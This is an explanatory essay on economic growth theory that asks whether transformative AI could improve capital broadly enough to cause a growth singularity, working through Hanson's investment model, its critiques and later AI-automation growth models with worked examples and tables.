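# Could transformative AI improve capital broadly enough to cause a growth singularity?

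## What a growth singularity is and why the breadth of capital matters

A growth singularity is a period in which the economy grows far faster than at any time in the historical record. Enthusiasts for various technologies have often predicted one. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked what a technology would have to do to cause one. He starts from the puzzle that an invention can be spectacular and used everywhere, yet barely change the world's growth rate.

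Hanson argued that if the cost of generating electricity fell nearly to zero, the economy would gain only a little in the short term, because most of what consumers pay for is delivery. Factories would also still need machines, workers, land and permits, which would be no cheaper. Computers already faced a similar limit when he wrote. Hardware was getting cheaper very fast, but nobody could train people as fast to understand both computers and the trade in which a firm wanted to use them. He concluded that a new technology sets off very fast growth only if it greatly raises the return on the worst investment that anyone in the world still makes. To do that, it has to improve almost every form of capital, meaning anything that helps to make products or more capital.

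### Three outcomes that share a name

"Singularity" can refer to at least three different paths for income, and a technology that produces one of them need not produce the others.

A one-off jump in output, which economists call a level effect, leaves people permanently richer but doesn't change the growth rate afterwards. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that US growth has held at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) reports one of his illustrative calculations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP ends up 19% higher. If that gain arrived over ten years, which would be quick, growth would run at about 3.8% a year for the decade and then fall back to 2%.

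A lasting move to faster exponential growth is a much bigger event. Growth is exponential when output rises by the same percentage every year, and small differences in that percentage compound into large ones. Income doubles in 35 years at 2% a year, in about 5 years at 15%, and in about 2.6 years at 30%. Ten years of growth makes people 22% richer at 2% a year, but almost fourteen times as rich at 30%. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares a decade of 20% growth to about 90 years of progress at the old 2%, which was enough time to get from covered wagons to rockets.

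In the strict mathematical sense, a growth singularity is a finite-time singularity, in which the growth rate rises so fast that modelled output becomes infinite on a definite date.

Hanson had very fast growth in mind, not infinite output. He examined the speculation that the economy might come to grow as fast as computing power, which had doubled about every two years for half a century, or roughly 41% growth a year. Later writers use a slightly lower threshold. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, counts growth as explosive when gross world product, the combined output of all countries, rises by more than 30% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, exclude recoveries by requiring a year's output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and it recovered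 to 95 the next year, the growth rate would be 36%, but output would still be lower than before the disaster.

The 2026 working paper *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* uses "explosive" differently, to mean superexponential growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. An economy whose annual growth rose from 2.0% to 2.1% and then to 2.2% would be on an explosive path in that sense, even though its growth was far below 30%. Steady growth of 35% a year would exceed the 30% threshold but would not be superexponential.

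Speed also ties the subject to catastrophic risk. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI progress sped up drastically, society would have less time to steer away from dangers or adapt to them. Events would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare beforehand. Their argument is about AI capabilities rather than GDP, and the two can grow at different rates. Jones observes that slow essential tasks hold back the economic benefits of AI, while someone who wants to do harm may need to break only one link in the chain of tasks.

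### How output can reach infinity on a date

The arithmetic behind a finite-time singularity is short. Write Y for output and suppose that it obeys

dY/dt = cY^(1+e)

where c and e are positive constants. Divide both sides by Y and the growth rate turns out to be cY^e, so a richer economy grows faster. With e = 0.5, every doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.41, and each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. Start at 3% a year. Output first doubles after 19.5 years, doubles again after another 13.8, and again after 9.8. An endless series of intervals that shrink in this way has a finite sum, here about 67 years. In general the date comes after 1/(e × initial growth rate) years. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive the same result for a model in which technology feeds on itself.

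In this example, the growth rate reaches 30% only after 60 years, when output is a hundred times its starting level. All further increases in output and its growth rate happen in the remaining six or seven years.

The date also depends heavily on e. With e = 1 the wait is 33 years, and with e = 0.1 it is 333 years. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a version of the model where improvements arrive at random. They show that the expected wait can be infinite even for someone who is certain that e is above zero but unsure how close to zero it is. They also apply the formula to AI software instead of income. With e = 0.39 and software quality improving at a rate equivalent to doubling every four and a half months, the formula gives a date under 17 months away. They say their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development.

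One such date, Friday, 13 November 2026, has already passed. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a curve of this family to two thousand years of world population, and it reached infinity on that day. The curve implied more than 25 billion people by 2020. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), published that day, compares this with a United Nations estimate of about 8.2 billion for 2024. The curve looked convincing for decades. By one historian's account, population fell behind it only around 1993, after people in much of the world had begun to have fewer children. Its good fit to past data did not keep it accurate once the mechanism behind population growth changed.

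Few people who use these equations take the infinity literally, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field does. The usual view is that some limit takes over before the date arrives, though the curve may still describe much of the rise in output. Ord also notes that growth could accelerate forever without output reaching infinity at any date. If output grew according to dY/dt = Y log Y, for instance, it would outrun every exponential but remain finite in every year. Aghion and colleagues call growth whose rate rises without bound but stays finite a "Type I" explosion, and growth that reaches infinity at a finite date a "Type II" explosion. The distinction matters less for Hanson's question, since growth would pass 30% a year on either path.

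### Capital, returns and the worst project

Hanson uses "capital" in the broadest sense that economists use. A concert is a product, and the musicians' skills are part of the capital that makes it. A baker's capital includes her oven, her shop, her training, her recipes and the software that takes orders. The rate of return on a piece of capital is the value it adds in a year, after wear and running costs, as a share of its price. An oven that costs $10,000 and adds $1,000 a year returns 10%.

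Now suppose that the baker can borrow at 5%. A second oven would return 10%, a delivery van 7% and a repainted shop front just 5%. She does all three and stops there. The paint is her marginal project, the investment she makes with the lowest expected return. If someone then invents an oven that returns 20%, she will earn more on her oven, but the next dollar she saves will still go into something like paint and earn 5%. Her extra profit won't last either, because her rivals can buy the same oven. Hanson makes a similar claim about the world economy, that growth depends on what additional saving can earn, and a few highly profitable projects do little to change that.

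Improving one sector raises output less than improving nearly all of them. Suppose a loaf of bread costs a dollar to make, including two cents for software. Software is about 2% of the US economy, according to Conversable Economist. If software became free, the loaf would cost 98 cents. Across all goods, the economy would get about 2% more out of the same resources, leaving aside any new uses that people find for free software. This would be a one-time gain equal to a year of ordinary growth.

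Suppose a different technology doubles the productivity of everything used to make and deliver the loaf: ovens, vans, mills, farmland, the bakers' skills and the factories that build the ovens. The loaf now costs 50 cents, but the larger change is in investment. The same share of capital, set aside to make new capital, makes twice as much of it each year, so the return on every investment in the list roughly doubles, and even the paint returns 10%. The new capital then helps make more capital. How long the faster growth lasts depends on whether the economy runs short of something it cannot make more of, such as land.

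How much one scarce input can hold back the rest depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Butter and margarine substitute well, but a baker with no dough gains nothing from a tenth oven. The elasticity is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If it is above 1, a plentiful input can eventually stand in for a scarce one, but if it is below 1, every input is essential, and an input that stops growing eventually limits output, however abundant the others become. Aghion and colleagues describe this second case as production with weak links. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts today's elasticity between labour and capital as a whole at no more than 1. Adding machines for a fixed number of workers therefore brings diminishing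 gains, and rich countries have kept growing by making each worker more productive.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the growth in output that remains after economists subtract the contributions of measured capital and labour. If a bakery plans its shifts better and sells 3% more bread with the same ovens, ingredients, staff and hours, its TFP rises by 3%. A technology that improved nearly all capital should raise TFP a lot, although some of the improvement may be measured as better equipment and so count as capital instead.

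The history of general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, suggests that wide use alone does not satisfy Hanson's condition. Electricity, the standard example, lit bakeries and then made refrigerators and electric mixers possible. It reached almost every business, as computers did later, but US growth stayed near 2% throughout, and none of these technologies raised it for long. Conversable Economist mentions that the whole run of inventions may have been needed just to keep growth at 2%, in which case each contributed a great deal.

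Whether AI would be any different depends partly on what "transformative AI" means, and the literature has two definitions. Davidson reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra uses the term for AI that drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year. That definition is useful for forecasting, but it makes very fast growth almost true by definition. Trammell and Korinek instead define it as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour that capital can drive growth on its own. A baker with such AI could double her output by buying robot bakers along with the ovens, and other robots could build both. A program that wrote her recipes and kept her accounts would not meet this definition, however capable it was, as long as a person had to load the oven.

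Trammell and Korinek conclude that, on that definition, growth speeds up radically under almost any standard assumptions. The case for treating AI as an exception to the record is that labour goes into making nearly every product and nearly every kind of capital, from software to sewers. A machine that could replace labour across the board would therefore come closer to Hanson's condition than electricity or the computer did. Land, raw materials and regulatory approval would remain on his list of possible bottlenecks.

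## Investment theory: the return on the worst project

Hanson treats investment as a market in which savers supply capital and projects demand it. Savers supply capital when they put part of their income into ovens, training or research instead of spending it. Investors start with the most profitable projects that current technology makes possible, so the return on the next project falls as they invest more. Savers want a higher return to save a larger share of their income. Supply and demand meet at the marginal project, which is the least profitable one that savers will still fund.

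The demand curves in his diagram are made up, as he admits, but he argues that the supply curve has a definite shape. It is fairly flat for most of its length, so a slightly higher return produces much more saving. At a certain share of income it turns sharply upwards, and beyond that point higher returns produce no more saving.

The bend gives the economy two modes of growth. In the slow mode, on the flat part, better technology mostly makes people save more, and the market return barely moves. In the fast mode, on the steep part, saving has almost reached its limit, so better projects compete for a pool of capital that can hardly expand. The return then rises with technology, and growth can rise with it. Hanson placed the world of 1998 on the flat part and thought it might be midway through the bend in about a century.

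### Why a few excellent projects are not enough

If an invention lets a tenth of all projects earn 100% a year, it is not obvious why growth should stay slow just because the worst project still earns 5%. Hanson answers that investors compete to get to the good projects first and use up the surplus in the process.

Few people hold a long-term exclusive right to try something. Anyone may plan a new kind of car, a colony on the moon or a film with a particular gimmick. Suppose that a lunar mine would return 3% a year if built today, and that this return rises by one point for every year of waiting because rockets keep improving. The market return is 5%. A company with a permanent claim to the site could wait seven years and earn 10%. Without such a claim, somebody builds the mine in year two, as soon as it returns 5%, because anyone who waits for a higher return will find the site taken.

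Large profits do exist. When Hanson wrote, Microsoft's hold on PC operating systems gave it many attractive investments that no rival could make. But companies had earlier competed in an open race for that position, and they tried harder because the prize was so large. An investor at the start of that race cared about whether the whole gamble would pay a competitive return.

A technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more productive may not change returns or growth if investors anticipate it. Growth can increase more if the technology instead creates many new projects, each slightly better than the current worst one, because this gives people a reason to save more.

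That kind of breadth is hard to achieve, because any slow input holds back the rest. Hanson's list of possible bottlenecks includes waste disposal, advertising channels and courts, and he treats time as a possible bottleneck too. If a factory takes six months to design and eighteen to license and build, software that designs it overnight shortens the wait by only a quarter. Hanson suspected that people who expected the economy to speed up in step with computers had overlooked such delays.

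In the journal's commentary, Kathryn Aegis asked whether digital currencies might be the sort of technology Hanson meant. He doubted that they came close, since regulation blocks most new markets and better money would not unblock them. Billy Brown suggested that molecular manufacturing could make cars cost pennies while national output grew only modestly. Hanson replied that a rapid fall in the price of most goods would appear in official statistics as fast growth. The question at issue was whether prices would fall that fast, and Brown conceded the point.

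### From four equations to a growth rate

Hanson's technical appendix reduces the argument to four equations:

- Supply of capital: r = p + ag
- Capital rental: r = iA
- Accounting: g + n = sA
- Demand for capital: A = A(s)

In the supply equation, r is the market rate of return after inflation, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, p is the rate at which people discount the future, and a is their aversion to risk. When a is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, so a saver who expects to be 2% richer next year values a dollar received then about 2% less. If she also discounts the future by 3% a year, she wants a return of 5%. Hanson derives both preferences from evolution. A child carries half of a parent's genes, so natural selection should favour parents who value resources a generation away half as much as resources today. With a generation of 23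 years, that is a discount rate of 3% a year.

In the rental equation, A is the total return on the worst project after subtracting wear, including the part that goes to people other than the investor. Internality, i, is the investor's share of that return. If a baker invents a new loaf and rivals copy it, she may collect only half the value she created, so i is 0.5. An i above 1 means that part of the investor's profit comes from harm to others.

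The accounting equation gives the overall growth rate, where n is population growth and s is the share of the world's capital used to make more capital. If s is 34% and that capital yields 10% a year, the total grows by 3.4% a year, of which 1.4 points provide for new people and 2 points raise consumption per person. Hanson's s is much larger than the saving rate in national accounts because it includes education and research as well as buildings and machines.

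The last equation describes projects ordered from best to worst. A(s) is the return on the worst project that investors fund when they invest a share s.

The first three equations give the supply curve. Together, the first two give iA = p + ag. Since g = sA − n, this becomes iA = p + asA − an, and collecting the terms in A gives

A = (p − an)/(i − as)

As s approaches i/a, the denominator shrinks towards zero and A heads for infinity, which is where the curve turns up. Substituting A back into g = sA − n gives growth per person:

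g = (sp − in)/(i − as)

Hanson's paper gives s(p − n)/(i − as) here. When a is 1, this equals total growth, g + n, rather than growth per person, but the slip doesn't affect his conclusions.

With his values of p = 3%, n = 1.4%, a = 1 and i = 0.5, the supply curve looks like this:

| Share of capital making more capital (s) | Total return on the worst project (A) | Market return (r) | Growth per person (g) |
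|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 4% | 1% |
| 34% | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 8% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 16% | 13% |
| 47.5% | 64% | 32% | 29% |
| 49% | 160% | 80% | 77% |

The 34% row is Hanson's estimate for 1995. Between that row and the last, saving rises by less than half while growth rises almost fortyfold. When saving reaches 47.5%, total output grows by about 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. The worst funded project would then have to yield 64% a year, more than six times the 1995 figure.

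The supply and rental equations alone also give g = (iA − p)/a, which does not include the returns on the best projects. With Hanson's numbers, growth per person is half the total return on the worst project, minus three points.

### Three conditions and a date

In Hanson's model, a singularity requires three conditions. First, i must be smaller than a. With a at 1, this means investment must on balance benefit people who did not invest. If i were 1.2, the supply curve would reach 100% saving when the worst project paid 8% and growth per person was 6.6%, and the equations have no solution with faster growth. Second, s must be very close to i/a. Third, the return on the worst project at that level of saving must be far above p. Population growth is also limited, because the curve keeps its shape only while p is larger than a × n. Doubling the population growth of 1998 would take n to 2.8%,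 just short of that limit.

In the model, the second condition is met once the other two hold, as long as people respond to returns in the way the supply equation assumes. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes the fast mode as requiring fine-tuning of the saving rate and the investor's share, and Hanson writes that the two must be "carefully balanced". But savers in the model do this balancing themselves. They would choose to save 49% if the worst project paid 160%, and 49.5% if it paid 320%.

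Hanson did not expect one invention to meet the third. He thought it more plausible that all new technologies together would push the economy up the curve over many decades, and he used the historical record to estimate when. Dividing the accounting equation by the rental equation gives s/i = (g + n)/r, so the ratio of saving to internality depends only on growth rates and the assumed preferences. He put this ratio at 13% in 1750, 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. It rose by about a fifth of a percentage point a year, and a straight line through the figures reaches 100% around 2150.

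The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, doubted this part of the paper. Hanson had data for only two countries in 1750 and called the growth estimate for that year very crude, which left three points on the line. Bostrom asked how much the date would move if the parameters changed. The date depends heavily on the discount rate. At 2% instead of 3%, the line through 1825 and 1995 reaches 100% around 2060, and at 4% it does so around 2245. If risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, the curve turns up when s/i is only 50%, and the economy of 1995 had already covered 97% of the distance to that point while growing at 2%.

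Hanson did not dispute the criticism. He said he had offered the figures mainly to show roughly where the economy had been within the model. By then he was working on describing long-run growth differently, as a sum of exponentials. The 2150 date is best read as an illustration.

### If savers change

Hanson assumes that human patience and attitudes to risk stay as they evolved, so technology moves the demand curve while the supply curve stays fixed. Bostrom suggested that the supply curve had already shifted because saving became safer. A saver in 1750 might lose everything to a monarch, an uprising or the plague, and people may have saved more as such risks fell. If so, some of the rise in Hanson's figures came from that shift and not from movement along the curve towards its steep part. Hanson agreed that this made sense and added that testing it would take historical data on the risks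 people perceived, since investors seem to act as if severe downturns were more likely than the recent record suggests.

AI could also change who does the saving. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect full automation to leave the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors in control of almost everything. By the accounting equation, output cannot grow faster than A. If these owners saved all their income and the worst project still paid 10%, output would therefore grow by 10% a year, or 8.6% per person. That is more than four times the 1995 rate, but only a third of the threshold for explosive growth. Even this estimate is too high, because so much extra saving would push investors into worse projects.

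Past accumulation ran into that limit. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, a response to Trammell and Patel, recounts that as societies built up capital, returns fell fast enough to stop capital's share of income from exploding. According to the response, returns would plausibly fall more slowly once robots could do enough of what workers do. But that would be a change in the demand for capital, which owners could not bring about by saving.

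In Caballero's (2026) model, from *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, AI moves the supply curve. AI capital shifts income towards owners who save a lot, and over time their saving lowers the interest rate. The economy can then have more than one self-sustaining state, including one with much more capital. If investors priced everything correctly, the economy would never get there from the low-capital state, but temporary optimism about AI could move it there. The high-capital state has a low interest rate, however, whereas Hanson's fast mode needs a very high one. An economy could therefore become much richer in capital without getting any closer to a singularity in Hanson's sense.

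*Uneven Growth* (2022) finds an effect in the opposite direction. In its model, shocks occasionally break up fortunes. The return on wealth exceeds the discount rate by the product of the frequency of those shocks, a preference parameter that plays the same role as Hanson's a, and capital's share of income after depreciation. Automation raises the return by raising that share. With shocks at a rate of 4% a year and a parameter of 1, a rise in the capital share from 30% to 90% would add 2.4 percentage points to the return, but explosive growth would require the market return to rise by about 27 points.

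People might instead respond to high returns by saving less, since they could afford to. Trammell and Korinek note that in some models AI moves income to people who save more than wage earners do, while in others retirees eager to spend own most of the capital. They show that lower saving can't prevent growth from accelerating if the productivity of capital keeps rising and a stays below some fixed ceiling. In Hanson's terms, g = (iA − p)/a keeps rising with A for any fixed a.

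The exception is if a rises without limit as people grow richer, as it would for owners who already have all they want. With a at 5, if the worst project returned 32%, growth per person would be 2.6% instead of 13%. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* argues that output might even shrink if income moved from workers, who spend most of what they earn, to owners who were close to satiated. The paper calls the necessary conditions "not too crazy", at least when taken individually.

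### Who collects the return

Hanson set internality (i) at 50% "somewhat arbitrarily", and his historical figures cannot improve on that guess because they give only the ratio s/i, which is the same whatever i is. He called this ignorance a cause for concern.

The guess matters because a technology must be much more productive at the margin to produce the same growth when imitators pick up most of the gains. For total output to grow by 30% a year, the market return must be about 32% whatever the internality, i. The total return on the worst project is the market return divided by i, so it would have to be about 63% if investors keep half of the benefit, 126% if they keep a quarter and 40% if they keep four-fifths. If investors captured the whole benefit, they would save 84% even if the worst project still paid 10%, and growth would be 7% per person.

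AI could raise or lower internality. Investors may collect little if others can quickly copy what an AI system discovers. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) points to a reason internality could rise. If a person's control over AI labour depends on how rich she is when the technology arrives, she has an incentive to build up wealth beforehand, even if her tastes have not changed. To the extent that savers are only competing for shares of the same labour, one person's gain is another's loss. In Hanson's model, such competition raises i. The first of his three conditions would fail if i rose above 1. Bostrom thought it hard to predict whether superintelligence and nanotechnology would help or harm people who had not invested.

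The argument about races also assumes that nobody holds lasting rights to projects. If firms did hold them, the owner of the lunar site could wait for her 10%, and the average project would earn more than the marginal one. Hanson notes that this amounts to a lower i in his equations. A few superb projects still could not drive growth by themselves, because people whose consumption was growing by 29% a year would want a return of about 32% before they funded anything. A shopfront repainting that paid 5% would find no backers. Growth can continue at that speed only if the worst funded project pays about 32%, whoever owns the projects.

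A technology can therefore raise the return on the worst project that still gets funded either by improving the bad projects or by creating so many good ones that investors abandon the bad ones. In the second case, the good projects have to absorb nearly all the world's saving without their own returns falling much.

Bostrom raised the more radical possibility that nobody could enforce property rights after a singularity and that few competing agents might remain. Hanson replied that a collapse of property rights would dramatically change some of the model's parameters but not invalidate it. He was fairly confident that competition would survive. He agreed that superintelligence and nanotechnology might well have very wide uses, but he was more sceptical than Bostrom about how fast early breakthroughs in either would lead to advanced ones.

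### One kind of capital or many

Hanson's model has a single generic form of capital. It treats ovens, vans and accountancy skills as the same thing, so anything that improves one improves them all. The equations show that the return on the worst project must be very high, but not that a technology has to improve almost every form of capital to raise the return that high. Hanson relies on a separate argument about bottlenecks for that claim.

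Sandberg describes an input-output model with many kinds of capital, which records how much of every other sector's output each sector needs for current production and for new equipment. If the sectors reinvest everything they make, the economy settles into exponential growth at a rate that depends on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of those requirements, which measures how well the sectors reproduce one another. Reinvestment alone produces no singularity in this model, since the growth rate stays constant unless technology changes the requirements.

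A simple model with ten types of machine shows how much breadth can matter. The types form a ring, where each builds the next and the tenth builds the first. The economy's growth rate is the geometric mean of the ten rates at which they build. If every rate is 10% a year, the economy grows at 10%. If one type becomes ten times as productive, growth rises only to 12.6%. The same improvement raises growth to 32% in five types and to 100% in all ten.

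Suppose instead that just one of the ten types can build copies of itself, at 50% a year, and the other nine stay as they were. The stock of that machine then grows by at least 50% a year. Since it builds the next type, which builds the one after, the whole ring eventually grows at least that fast. Without self-replication, this would require improvements in more than half the ring. Self-replication therefore avoids Hanson's requirement of breadth, provided that the machine can copy itself without scarce inputs from outside the ring.

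Trammell and Korinek discuss a case of this kind, in which capital can replace labour in making capital goods but not in making consumption goods. Machines then multiply rapidly, but the effect on consumption depends on how essential workers remain in making consumption goods. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in that sector is below 1, consumption can grow only as fast as technology makes workers more productive, however many machines there are. If it is exactly 1, a third of the growth in capital might pass through to consumption, so capital growing at 60% a year would raise consumption by 20% a year. They set that case aside because it depends on one exact value. Since Hanson's g measures consumption, a boom confined to machines that make machines would not count as a singularity in his model.

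He left it to anyone who proposed such a technology to explain, in standard economic terms, why it should meet his conditions. In a separate model from the same year, he himself examined machines that can replace workers as one candidate.

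## Growth models in which capital does the work of labour

Labour goes into nearly every kind of capital, so machines that could do any worker's job are the most promising way to meet Hanson's condition. Simple growth models show the few assumptions that determine how much faster an economy with such machines would grow.

### The brake that labour puts on capital

Economists usually start from an equation that turns inputs into output:

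Y = AK^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. (In Hanson's investment model, A meant the return on the worst project.) The exponent α is capital's share of income, about a third. If a town doubles its ovens, vans and shops but keeps the same bakers, output rises by 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26, and output per unit of capital falls by 37%.

This fall eventually stops growth. Suppose people save 20% of output, capital wears out at 5% a year, and a dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year. Capital then grows by 20% × 0.4 − 5% = 3% a year. But once capital per worker has doubled, a dollar of capital yields only about 25 cents, and all the saving goes into replacing worn-out capital. From then on, only better technology can make workers more productive.

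Now let machines do everything that labour does. The robot bakers double along with the ovens, so twice the capital makes twice the output, and the equation becomes Y = AK. Output per unit of capital stops falling, and

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

The economy in the example can now grow at 3% a year forever without any new technology, but this is far from a singularity. If people save 50% instead of 20%, it grows at 15%. If output per unit of capital also doubles, to 0.8, it grows at 35%. Replacing labour removes one limit on growth, but explosive growth also requires much more saving and more productive capital.

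The change also raises the return on an extra dollar of capital from about 13 cents a year to the full 40 cents, or from 8 cents to 35 after wear. The return is lower before the change because most of the income from production goes to workers. In Hanson's equations, a total return of 35% produces growth of 14.5% a year per person, about half of what explosive growth requires. The calculation assumes that a dollar spent on robots and ovens still yields 40 cents, which depends on the price of robots.

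### The price of a machine worker

A few months after the singularity paper, Hanson's *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) announced a model of machines that could replace workers instead of just helping them. The full version, in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, combines technology, labour, computers and all other capital. A machine worker counts as labour but costs as much as a computer. While computers are expensive, nobody buys one to do a person's job, and wages rise with output. Once the price falls far enough, firms buy as many machine workers as they can use.

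His growth rate comes from one formula:

growth = (g + a × n + c × d)/(1 − b − c)

Here g is the growth rate of general technology (1% a year), n is population growth (1.5% a year), and d is the rate at which computer prices fall (about 35% a year, because he assumed they halve every two years). The weights a, b and c measure how much human labour, other capital and computers contribute to output. He set them at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02 for the period before machine workers arrive, which gives economic growth of 4.3% a year. Afterwards computers take over labour's weight, so a drops to zero and c rises to 0.27. Growth then rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

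The jump depends mostly on d, the rate at which computers get cheaper. If computers stopped getting cheaper once they replaced labour, the formula would give 4.3% growth, the same as before. If their price halved every ten years, it would give about 12%, and 30% growth would require a halving roughly every three years. The boom in this model happens because a rapidly improving input takes over a quarter of the economy.

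Hanson called his parameters conservative, and in one respect they are. The weights add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. Raising the weights by a fifth cuts the doubling time to less than six months. He also found that if a fifth of labour's weight is reserved for people, perhaps because customers like being served by a human, output still doubles every 27 months, or grows about 31% a year. But other features of the model favour fast growth. It ignores depreciation, makes new capital available at once, and assumes that every kind of capital takes the same mix of inputs to produce. Under the last assumption, improvements in capital are automatically broad, which Hanson had asked inventors to prove in his singularity paper.

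He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience, where moving just 4% of labour's weight to machines is enough to turn steady growth into endless acceleration. He set this version aside to stay conservative. It is weak evidence anyway, because the outcome depends on differences of a hundredth of a point in parameters he chose to reproduce the familiar growth rate.

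Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap AI workers must be for growth to exceed 30% a year. In their model, technology is constant, labour has a weight of 0.7, and investment can buy either ordinary capital or AI workers. With figures for the US workforce and capital stock, an AI worker must cost less than $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7), or about $15,000 at a saving rate of 20%.

Their estimate of the actual price was also about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. This covers only the computing power, since nobody had software that could use it as well as a brain does. If the brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the price is $150,000, and the economy would have to save everything it produced.

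The $15,000 estimate looks too low even on their own assumptions. The model requires the price of a worker that lasts, but the estimate covers only one year of thinking, priced by the computation that a dollar buys over a chip's three-year life. On their figures, a chip costs $60,000 including electricity and can run about 1.6 brains, or $37,500 per worker. The saving rate would then have to be about 38%, and higher still to replace chips that wear out. The estimate also omits the cost of bodies. By their figure, an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth at a 20% saving rate would be only about 6% a year before depreciation. But they expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, so correcting the chip price would delay their result by three or four years.

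### More inputs and better ideas

The models described so far take technological progress as given. Davidson argues that replacing labour would also make progress speed up as the economy grew, as do Erdil and Besiroglu.

If a robot baker and its oven make 100 loaves a day, a second robot with a second oven makes another 100. Doubling all the inputs doubles output even if nobody learns anything new. But a bigger economy can also pay for more research, and when research produces a better recipe, every bakery can use it without using it up. Doubling the inputs then more than doubles output, which economists call increasing returns to scale.

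Davidson argues that this loop has operated before. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further, so growth accelerated. The loop broke around 1900, as richer societies began to have fewer children. AI could restore it because extra output could buy extra AI workers.

In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth accelerates towards a finite-time singularity if β plus the contribution of research is greater than 1, where β is the combined weight of the inputs that investment can multiply. Research contributes about 0.32, based on an estimate by Bloom and colleagues of how much harder ideas get to find. This means that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25%. With human labour in short supply, β is about a third and the sum is only 0.65. If machines replace all labour, β is close to 1. Growth accelerates as long as β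 is above 0.68, so land and other fixed inputs could have nearly a third of the weight without preventing the acceleration.

This kind of acceleration can still take a long time. If doubling research spending doubles the flow of new ideas, their figures imply an exponent e of roughly 0.24 in the equation dY/dt = cY^(1+e). An economy that started on that path with 3% growth would take about 125 years to reach 30%, while one that started at 15% would take about 14. The price of the first machine workers and the saving rate therefore matter in this model too.

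Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the objection that copying AI workers may not raise output the way population growth does. When a country's population doubles, its output may double because twice as many people each consume what people consumed before. Copying AI workers doesn't add consumers. If output is to grow a hundredfold with the same number of humans, each of them has to consume a hundred times as much, and that may require better goods instead of more of the old ones. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the richest people already live far better than the average with existing technology, so output can grow a lot before anyone has to invent anything. They concede that explosive growth would be much harder to reach if AI did not also speed up research.

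### What weak links do to the gains

The equation Y = AK^α L^(1−α) has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, which is a generous assumption about how easily capital can replace labour. Aghion and colleagues begin with a version by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which α rises as machines take over more tasks and income per worker grows at g/(1−α) a year, where g is the growth rate of A. If g is 1.33%, income per worker grows by 2% a year with a third of tasks automated, by 2.7% with half and by 13% with nine-tenths. In this model, two centuries of automation should have raised both the growth rate and capital's share of income, but in the United States both stayed fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. To explain this, Aghion and colleagues use a model in which output needs many tasks, either workers or machines perform each one, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks,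 σ, is below 1.

If Y₁, Y₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, output is

Y = (Y₁^ρ + Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

With σ below 1, ρ is negative. A task's share of total costs is its amount divided by Y, raised to the power ρ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive these shares for a competitive economy. Now suppose that AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks whose combined cost share is s. A negative power of infinity is zero, so those tasks drop out of the sum, and the remaining terms add up to (1 − s)Y^ρ. Raising that to the power 1/ρ gives the new output, which is the old output multiplied by

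(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software's cost share is about 2%. When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1, so infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, making the economy about 2% richer. Balsinde (2026) reports the same figure in a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti.

If cognitive work accounts for half of what labour earns, its share of all inputs is about a third. With σ at 0.3, making cognitive work infinitely productive then raises output by 19%, the same gain that Conversable Economist reports from Jones's essay. (If cognitive work were half of all inputs, the gain would be 35%.) With σ at 0.75, output becomes 3.4 times as large.

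The formula leaves the inputs to all other tasks where they were. Erdil and Besiroglu instead let the workers and equipment that AI displaces move to the remaining tasks, which multiplies output by a further 1/(1 − s):

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ | Output if displaced inputs stay idle | Output if they all move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
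| Cognitive work (a third) | 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.8 times |
| Cognitive work (a third) | 0.75 | 3.4 times | 5.1 times |
| 90% of all tasks | 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 95% of all tasks | 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |

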